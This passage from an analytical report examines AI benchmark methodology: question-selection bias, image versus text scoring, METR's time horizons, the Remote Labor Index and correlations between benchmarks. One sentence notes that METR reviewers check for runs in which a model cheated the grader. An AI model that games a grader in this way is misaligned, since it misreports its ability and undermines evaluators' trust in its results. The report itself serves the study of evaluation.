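The Google researchers collected social media posts about AI models making silly mistakes and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They tried each question four times on five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI). A question qualified only if at least one of those 20 attempts gave a wrong answer. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a frontier model would look absurd for failing it. This produced 321 starting questions, some of which became the 136 families.

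Choosing questions because models got them wrong makes models look less reliable on easy questions than they are. If models get 100 of 1,000 easy questions wrong 10% of the time and the other 900 wrong 0.5% of the time, their overall error rate is 1.45%. The rule of at least one error in 20 attempts would keep about 88 of the first group and 86 of the second, and the error rate on those questions would be about 5.3%, more than three times as high. The exam is good for finding where models are unreliable and which ones are more reliable, but it can't show how often they fail at simple tasks in general.

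The choice of models for the trial also affected which questions were included. One of the five was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, so some questions may be in the exam only because it failed them, even though no frontier model did. Google and Anthropic each had two models whose failure could add a question, and OpenAI had one. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the exam may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's.

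Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models had failed, which let in many with wrong official answers. This is unlikely to be a serious problem here. A wrong official answer would normally count against every model, so a score of 98% suggests there are at most about 11.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, argues that designers should establish whether people can solve a question without considering how models do on it. Otherwise, a finding that the questions are "easy for people and hard for AI" partly reflects how the designers picked them.

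Models score far below people on some other tests that people find easy. Humanity's Sixth Sense has questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room has unspoken authority. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on it, compared with 93.1% for people, according to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

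The best reported scores on tests that are easy for people include 11%, 54% and 98%. These scores come from different models and different kinds of task, and the test designers chose their questions in different ways, so none of the scores measures how well AI models interpret images in general.

### The same puzzle as numbers and as a picture

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on vision by giving a model the same problem as an image and as text. ARC puzzles suit this comparison well. People solve them as coloured grids, but testers usually give them to models as tables of digits from 0 to 9, one for each colour. Human and AI scores on ARC-AGI-1 therefore usually come from different forms of the test.

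Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two forms on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Three models attempted every puzzle once as text and once as an image, both with and without the ability to run Python code. These are the results at medium reasoning effort:

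| | Text | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 did slightly better than people, but all three models failed almost every puzzle presented as an image. They often got even the size of the grid wrong. Python helped o3 because the model could use image-processing software to read the grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had also found that the version of GPT-4 with image input did substantially worse than the text version.

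The researchers also asked each model to state the rule it had found, and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designer intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encodes each colour, and removing the first two. This rule relies on arbitrary colour numbers and fits the demonstrations only by coincidence. It produced the wrong answer on the test grid, though similar rules happened to produce the right answer on other puzzles.

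When the models received the tasks as text and could use Python, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People might also have found number-based shortcuts if they had seen digits, but nobody has tested this.

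With images, the mismatch was reversed. When the models could use Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often identified the rule but couldn't copy the details of the picture accurately enough to solve the puzzle.

The text score therefore overstates how well these models grasped the intended ideas, and the image score understates it. The models' answers were consistent with their stated rules in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, though this doesn't prove that the models used those rules to reach their answers. The models date from 2025, so the measured gap is probably out of date.

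Models have improved quickly on at least one practical image test. Epoch AI photographed IKEA furniture during assembly, sometimes with deliberate mistakes, and asked models to find the errors by comparing 60 photos with the instructions. The leading model scored 28% in November 2025, according to *让 AI 学会“挑刺*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 80%, only six photos ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 70%, and Claude Opus 5 had scored 61%.

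Models also made different kinds of errors on this test. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models almost always reported a mistake, while earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI often missed mistakes. A test set with a larger share of correctly assembled furniture would favour the second group, even if no model's vision had improved.

### One test name, different inputs

Some widely used models can't take the furniture test. IT之家 reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 did not yet support images. To rank them against multimodal models, a tester has to leave out the image questions or give some models less information than others.

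Artificial Analysis includes GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, in its composite index, but gives some models less information than others on the test. The data company Surge AI created the benchmark. Each item has a PDF, a question and a list of expert-written criteria for grading the answer. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion (*GDP.pdf*, 2026).

Artificial Analysis runs 100 of these tasks, with 4,592 pages and 1,275 criteria in total, or about 46 pages and 13 criteria per task. Every model receives the full text, which software extracts from the PDF. What else it receives depends on the model and on the endpoint, the company service through which the tester reaches it:

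- A model that can't process images gets the text alone.
- A model that can process them normally also gets a picture of every page.
- If the endpoint limits the number of images, Artificial Analysis combines two to four pages in each picture. If that still isn't enough, the pictures cover only the first part of the document.
- If the pictures don't fit within the size limits at all, even a multimodal model gets only the text.

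Image resolution can also differ. Artificial Analysis starts at 150 dots per inch and goes down to 72 if necessary, which leaves less than a quarter of the pixels. A model might then be unable to read small chart labels that another model can read.

The scoring rule can turn a small disadvantage of this kind into a large one. A model that can't see one chart might get everything else right and still fail the task. If a model meets each criterion 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 77% of tasks with 13 criteria. At 95% per criterion, it would pass about 51%.

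Comparing a text-only model with a multimodal one on this test therefore measures how well each service answers questions about a PDF, given the input it can accept. The result is useful to a customer who has PDFs to process, because a model that can't see charts is worse for that job, but it doesn't show which model reasons better about the same evidence. Between two multimodal models, part of the gap may come from the endpoints' limits rather than from the models.

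Surge AI sends the original PDF to each company's own document feature, which may prepare the file in ways that outsiders can't see. Artificial Analysis avoids those features because it wants to compare models and not the software around them. It also uses a different AI model as the judge, and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with Surge AI's.

HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, includes 272 questions with images. Artificial Analysis gives text-only models just the words of those questions but still grades them on all 1,000. If a multimodal model and a text-only model each answered 60% of the text questions correctly, and the multimodal model did equally well on the image questions while the text-only model got none of them right, they would score 60% and about 44%.

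Separate scores for the 728 text questions would show that these two models were equal on everything both could read. GDP.pdf is harder to split this way because one document can mix text and charts. A tester would have to run the multimodal models a second time on the extracted text alone. The difference between a model's two scores would show how much the page images had helped it, and the tester could use the text-only scores to compare all the models on the same evidence.

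## Tests scored against human work time and paid projects

Even when two models take a test under identical conditions, a reader may not know what a score of 60% means in practice. Some evaluators therefore compare models with people at work. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how many freelance projects an AI agent completes at least as well as the professional who originally did them.

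Task length also has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100. In principle, one chart can cover both a 2020 model that completes tasks of a few seconds and a 2026 model that completes a day's work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human work time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. It describes task difficulty, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

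METR starts with tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks METR used until this autumn. Skilled people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

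According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR runs each model six times on every task. It aims to put equal effort into setting up each model rather than use identical settings, and it chooses a harness for each model after testing on a separate set of practice tasks. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated the grader.

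The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher curve, and β sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, two of GPT-5's horizons are enough to recover its curve. A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. With natural logarithms on the left side of the equation, these give α ≈ 4.01 and β ≈ 0.565. The curve then predicts 26% success on tasks that take a person eight hours, and 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

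A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to 27 hours

METR's published horizons allow some comparison between developers:

| Added to METR's chart | Model | Developer | 50% time horizon |
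|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | about 16 hours |

The first three figures come from tdo's post and predate a larger task suite that METR adopted in January 2026. The two Opus figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos Preview figure comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The chart isn't a complete ranking, because METR skips some models. In mid-2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

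The later figures are very imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, METR often had to guess how long people would need for them, and the best models were solving most of what remained. Small choices in the analysis therefore began to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which cut some of them by up to 20%. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

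On November 20 METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the time horizons of public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. For 2019 to 2025, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196 days, or less than fourfold growth a year.

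The two November figures are reasonably consistent. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months. The gap between 4.2 and 3.6 months could mean that progress has sped up, or it could come from the change of tasks.

The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November rate. Longer tasks should narrow such intervals for the best models, but they are expensive to make. Having four skilled people attempt one 27-hour task takes more than 100 hours of paid work, and some of them may fail.

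The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as they should have been, every horizon would be twice as long, but the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the reanalysis couldn't test for that.

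### Freelance projects with human judges

METR's tasks need answers that a program can check, which excludes most paid work. To build the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from other sources and much filtering, they had 240 projects in areas such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and their median price was $200.

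Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The agent gets only the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The researchers had tried a detailed checklist for each project but found that a design could satisfy it and still look unprofessional.

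In October 2025 the researchers tested six agents. The best, a commercial agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each and GPT-5 completed four, so the order meant very little. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

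Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable's lead is equivalent to almost 50 projects. If the models' errors are independent, chance could explain a gap of about 8 points, but not one of 20.

Differences in testing are harder to rule out. In 2025 the benchmark's makers chose the harnesses and oversaw the judging, while the 2026 figures come from a release by Anthropic, which developed two of the three models. The benchmark's rules allow any harness, and the choice affected even the low scores of 2025. GPT-5 completed four projects using a command line and two operating a desktop. Comparing the 2025 score of 2.5% with the 2026 score of 41.3% therefore assumes comparable harnesses and equally strict judges. The rise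 from six projects to about 99 is so large that better models almost certainly account for much of it. The twofold gap between Fable and Astra depends more on whether both had a harness that suited them.

The agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are reliable. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every submission was a failure, and two judges who each accepted 2.5% of submissions at random would agree about 95% of the time. At Fable's acceptance rate of 41%, random judges would agree only about half the time, so a high agreement rate on its work would be much better evidence. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time than the 2025 average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation.

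### Whether an hour or a project is a fixed amount

The best argument for using hours and paid jobs as measures is that people easily understand them. An employer can do more with "tasks that take a skilled person two hours" than with a score of 60% on an exam. But they are fixed units of AI capability only if an hour of one person's work is about as hard for an AI as an hour of another's. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any measure of AI capability has a fixed unit, and the evidence on hours and projects somewhat supports this view.

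How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR compares its testers to new hires or outside contractors, who don't know the project, and says its times probably overestimate what an experienced employee would need. METR also ignores failed attempts when it averages the times, much as ARC-AGI-3's efficiency baseline leaves out people who didn't complete the level. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Using experienced employees' times would probably lower them, and nobody knows whether the two corrections cancel.

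The kind of work matters even more. GPT-5's curve from METR's software tasks predicts about 21% success on a task that takes a person 11.5 hours, the median for the Remote Labor Index, but GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the projects. The freelancers reported their own hours, which may be inaccurate, but a twelvefold shortfall is more likely to reflect the work itself, much of which involved design, audio and video. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a METR study of video understanding in which human time barely predicted whether an AI would succeed, so a time horizon has little meaning for that kind of work.

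Even within AI research, agents succeed at different rates on benchmark tasks and real tasks that would take a person the same time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges reaches 50% at a little over two hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. In March the success rates were 23% and 13%, which puts the 50% point at about 50 minutes. The 50% point on OpenAI's tasks therefore doubled roughly every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's.

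In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam estimates an in-house horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80% on METR's chart. Some of this gap comes from how human time is measured, because employees who know a project would finish the same task faster than METR's contractors. Real tasks are also messier. METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that they succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

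Measuring the horizon at a 50% success rate also makes the headline figure longer. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a chart based on it does not address reliability. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and expects the same at higher levels. This supports the growth rate, but the horizons still differ greatly in length. GPT-5's horizon at 80% was less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. OpenAI's in-house figures suggest that the trends can differ too. The same rough curves show the 50% horizon rising from 50 minutes in March to over two hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is weak evidence because it extends the curves far beyond the data.

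METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether multiplying a task's human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The old tasks can't show whether the relationship is steady beyond a day.

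Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of relative ability at software tasks even where its label in hours is misleading.

Projects vary as much as hours do, so the ranking of models can depend on whether projects or dollars are counted. In 2025 GPT-5 completed four of the freelance projects, worth $1,180 in total, while Grok 4 completed five, worth $858. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, so the projects it completed paid less than average. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to a client or working in a team, and work that judges can't easily assess in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Its projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. An agent that scored 100%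 could still be worse than people at the excluded work.

Evaluators have started to test some of what both measures miss. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 had matched or beaten professionals on two in five freelance projects.

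## How far the benchmarks overlap

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the benchmarks' tasks have little in common. Benchmarks can overlap in content, meaning that their tasks are similar, or in how they rank models, and one kind of overlap often occurs without the other.

MMLU-Pro asks multiple-choice questions in 14 academic subjects, while BBH is a set of reasoning puzzles. Yet Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that scores on the two have a correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models, where 1 is perfect. Anyone who knows a model's score on one can predict its score on the other quite accurately.

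Topic labels are a poor guide to overlap. BFCL, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, has 20 categories, but its results varied almost as if it had only one or two. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, but its results contained eight or nine distinct patterns.

### Four models and three tests

A small invented example shows how researchers measure overlap in ranking:

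| | Science | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Model B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model C | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Model D | 70% | 80% | 40% |

Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

The models rank in the same order on science and coding, so every d is 0 and the correlation is 1. On puzzles, A comes second instead of last, and B and C each drop one place. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation between puzzles and either of the other tests is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

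Principal component analysis analyzes all the tests together. It rescales each test's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so these three tests have a total variance of 3. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Next it finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

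Here the first component is 0.65 × science + 0.65 × coding + 0.41 × puzzles. Its variance is 2.26, or 75% of the total. All the weights are positive, so it works like an overall score, with D highest and A lowest. The second component is −0.29 × science − 0.29 × coding + 0.91 × puzzles, and it accounts for the other 25%. It is higher for models that do better on puzzles than their other scores suggest, and highest for A. There is no third component because the science and coding scores are perfectly correlated.

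### One large component and a small one

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 15 benchmarks, each pair having at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so sharing a topic made only a modest difference. (One sentence in the methods swaps the last two figures, but the newsletter post Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* confirms this order.)

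Some of the individual correlations are unreliable. Two unrelated tests with only five models in common would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

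The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to some image and video tests and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. The analyst couldn't interpret it until a colleague recognized the pattern as Claude. The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models. These ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not describe either company's current models.

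Other collections of scores also have one dominant factor (an unobserved quantity that several tests reflect). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Kearns describes two earlier studies in which the average correlation between tests was 0.56 across 29 models and 0.73 across 591 models, respectively.

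### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If a few factors explain most of the variation in scores, a model's known scores should predict its missing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on their mostly empty grid of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They hid some of the known scores, fitted the rest with different numbers of factors, and found that two factors predicted the hidden scores with the smallest errors.

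Their best general method, BenchPress, had a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores. Guessing each benchmark's average score gave an error of about 11 points, and adjusting that guess for the model's overall strength gave about 8. BenchPress uses three numbers per model, including an overall offset. A simpler method that uses two had an error of 5.1 points. On a larger grid from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

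The researchers also looked at small blocks of the grid that had no missing scores, where two components always explained more than 90% of the variance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the block with the most benchmarks, 13, had only six models, and data from six models can have at most five components.

The first factor was again a kind of overall score, with a positive weight for every benchmark. The second separated coding and long-text tests from web search and competition maths. Four of the five models with the highest values on the second factor were Claude models, much as in Epoch AI's analysis. But Epoch AI's second component put agent tasks on Claude's side, whereas this factor put web search, which is also an agent task, on the opposite side. The first factor is therefore much more consistent across datasets than the second.

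Topics also mattered little for prediction. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the other benchmarks in the same category as the one they were predicting, the errors didn't change detectably.

They then asked which five benchmarks a tester should run to predict scores on the rest. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever benchmark reduced the error most. The resulting five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (a programming contest rating), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, and the median error was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaced Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1 with a coding test and two maths tests, had a median error of 4.55 points.

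The 3.93 figure is optimistic for two reasons. The researchers chose the five tests using the same scores they then predicted, and they counted the scores on those five tests as predictions with no error. There could be up to 420 such scores (5 × 84), or 16% of the total. If there were that many, only about 40% of the real predictions would be within 3.93 points of the actual score, and their median error would be higher.

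Even an error of 4 or 5 points is too large for comparing models with close scores. BenchPress put two models in the right order 92% of the time when their scores were at least 5 points apart, and 84% of the time across all pairs that weren't tied. Many of the flagship models in this report are less than 5 points apart on a given test.

### Why another analysis finds seven dimensions

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, reached a very different result from Epoch AI's data: 7.1 effective dimensions for 49 models on 31 benchmarks, and 5.7 for the stronger 25 of those models. (This is not the Wang who measured noise in paired comparisons.) If λ is the variance of each component, the number of effective dimensions is

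(Σλ)²/Σλ²

The result is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and 31 if 31 components share it equally. For the invented models above, it is 3²/(2.26² + 0.74²), or about 1.6.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. If one component has half the variance and 30 components of pure noise share the rest equally, the formula gives 3.9, although only the first component would help to predict anything. Conversely, models could have more than two abilities even if two factors predict best, because with so many scores missing, estimating a third factor might add more error than it removes.

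The number of factors also depends on the counting rule. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study that found eight factors in 44 benchmarks. That study reached eight partly by keeping every component with more variance than a single test, although random data also produce such components.

Differences in definition can't explain the whole gap, though. Epoch AI found that the first component accounts for half the variance, so the formula can give at most 4. It can give 7.1 only if the first component accounts for no more than 37%.

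Much of the remaining gap probably comes from imputation. Wang replaced missing scores with each benchmark's average, which weakens correlations. If half the scores on each of two tests are missing at random, this method halves the correlation between them. For 31 tests that all correlate at 0.73 with one another, the formula gives 1.8 effective dimensions. If half the scores are missing and averages replace them, it gives 6.2, even though the models' abilities haven't changed.

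Epoch AI instead filled each gap using the five most similar models. This tends to strengthen whatever pattern is already in the data, so it may make the common factor look larger than it is. Using only complete data isn't practical, because the largest usable block had only four benchmarks. Wang calls the estimate of 7.1 "indicative, not definitive".

The choice of models matters as well. Wang calculated effective dimensions for several leaderboards, first with all the models and then with only the half that had the highest average scores:

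| Data | All models | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 tests | 1.9 (458 models) | 2.9 (229 models) |
| Same leaderboard, old and new versions, 12 tests | 2.1 (295 models) | 4.8 (148 models) |
| LiveBench, 7 tests | 2.6 (37 models) | 4.7 (19 models) |
| Epoch AI, 31 tests | 7.1 (49 models) | 5.7 (25 models) |

Dropping the weaker models raised the number of dimensions in every case except Epoch AI's. The exception may be due to the small number of models, because even random scores seem to have fewer dimensions when there are fewer models. A formula from Sha and Zhao gives about 19 dimensions for random scores from 49 models on 31 tests, and about 14 for 25 models. As a share of those figures, Wang's number rose slightly, from 37% to 41%.

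### What old and weak models do to a correlation

The same effect appears in the invented example if we add two old models that come fifth and sixth on all three tests. The correlation between science and puzzles rises from 0.4 to 0.83, although nothing about the four newer models has changed. The squared rank differences still add up to 6, but n is now 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/210.

In an extreme case, two tests could rank the four newest models in opposite orders and still correlate at 0.88, if both ranked six older models below them in the same order. A buyer choosing among the four newest would then pick a different model depending on which test they used.

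Sha and Zhao report a similar effect in real models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, had a correlation of 0.50. In a selected group of 188, the correlation was −0.64. They attribute the reversal to model size, because large models tend to beat small ones on both tests. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own figures. For example, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the later model higher.

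Estimates for recent frontier models alone are scarce and rough. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and compared their scores on four tests. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance, and the average correlation between tests was 0.90. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, the figures were 64% and 0.43.

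Four models are too few to show that the common factor is weakening, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm it. The tests, such as GSM8K, were also old, and saturation lowers correlations because noise makes up more of the remaining gaps between models' scores.

The most recent comparison in this report is smaller still, with only three models, but they are the ones many buyers are choosing between. In Anthropic's November table, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierSWE rank Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon in the same order. AutomationBench moves Carbon from last to first, so its rank correlation with each of the other two benchmarks is −0.5.

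The lower correlations among strong models could arise even if their abilities were no more varied than those of weak models. Selecting the stronger half removes much of the variation in overall strength, so other differences make up more of what is left. A rough estimate of this effect assumes that a single bell-shaped factor produced all the correlations. On Wang's 12 tests, dropping the weaker half would then raise the effective dimensions from 2.1 to about 4.3, close to the 4.8 that Wang found. On the six-test leaderboard, the same calculation predicts a rise from 1.9 to 3.2, slightly more than the actual rise to 2.9.

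Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked whether their two factors worked for new models. They removed the 17 newest models, then used the older models and two thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest. Two factors still gave the best predictions on BenchPress's scale, while on raw scores one, two and three factors did about equally well. The common factor therefore still helps predict new models' scores, though it is much less useful for ranking the best few.

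### Where ARC-AGI fits

ARC-AGI's puzzles require almost no factual knowledge, so in content they have little in common with the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. In ranking they overlap a lot. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which introduces a benchmark based on detective stories, gives these correlations for the models that took every test:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The other ARC-AGI version | 0.87 | 0.87 |
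| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Watson & Holmes | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 correlate almost as strongly with scores on the expert exam as with scores on ARC-AGI-1. Scores on both versions of ARC-AGI correlate much less with rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. Small differences in the table, such as 0.78 against 0.84, could easily be noise.

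A similar figure for ARC-AGI-3 would have meant little at its launch, when scores were so low that the models' ranking depended on a handful of game levels. The grid that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled in May includes only the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

Other benchmark scores predict scores on the two ARC-AGI versions reasonably well. For each benchmark, the researchers identified the other benchmark that correlated with it most strongly. Neither ARC-AGI version was among the five benchmarks with the weakest best matches, and the fifth weakest had a correlation of 0.85. Each version therefore correlates at 0.85 or higher with at least one other benchmark, which may be the other version.

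These best matches overstate how closely the benchmarks agree, because some pairs have scores for only five models in common. The researchers cite GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web research, which correlate at 0.99 on five frontier models. Comparing a benchmark with 100 unrelated ones, on five models each, would produce about one correlation as strong as 0.96 or −0.96 by chance.

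ARC-AGI-1 was selected as one of the five best predictors, so it probably contains some information about other tests that the first four don't fully supply. Adding it would barely help if it ranked models exactly as those four did. It would also help little if it had nothing in common with the other benchmarks, because it would then improve predictions only for its own column, which has at most 84 of the 2,604 scores.

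That contribution seems modest and depends on the goal. The best set of five cheap tests, which didn't include ARC-AGI, had an error of 4.47 points, about half a point worse than the set that included it. When the researchers chose tests to get the order of models right, neither version of ARC-AGI was among the first seven picked. When they tried to minimize percentage errors, the procedure picked ARC-AGI-1 fifth and ARC-AGI-2 sixth.

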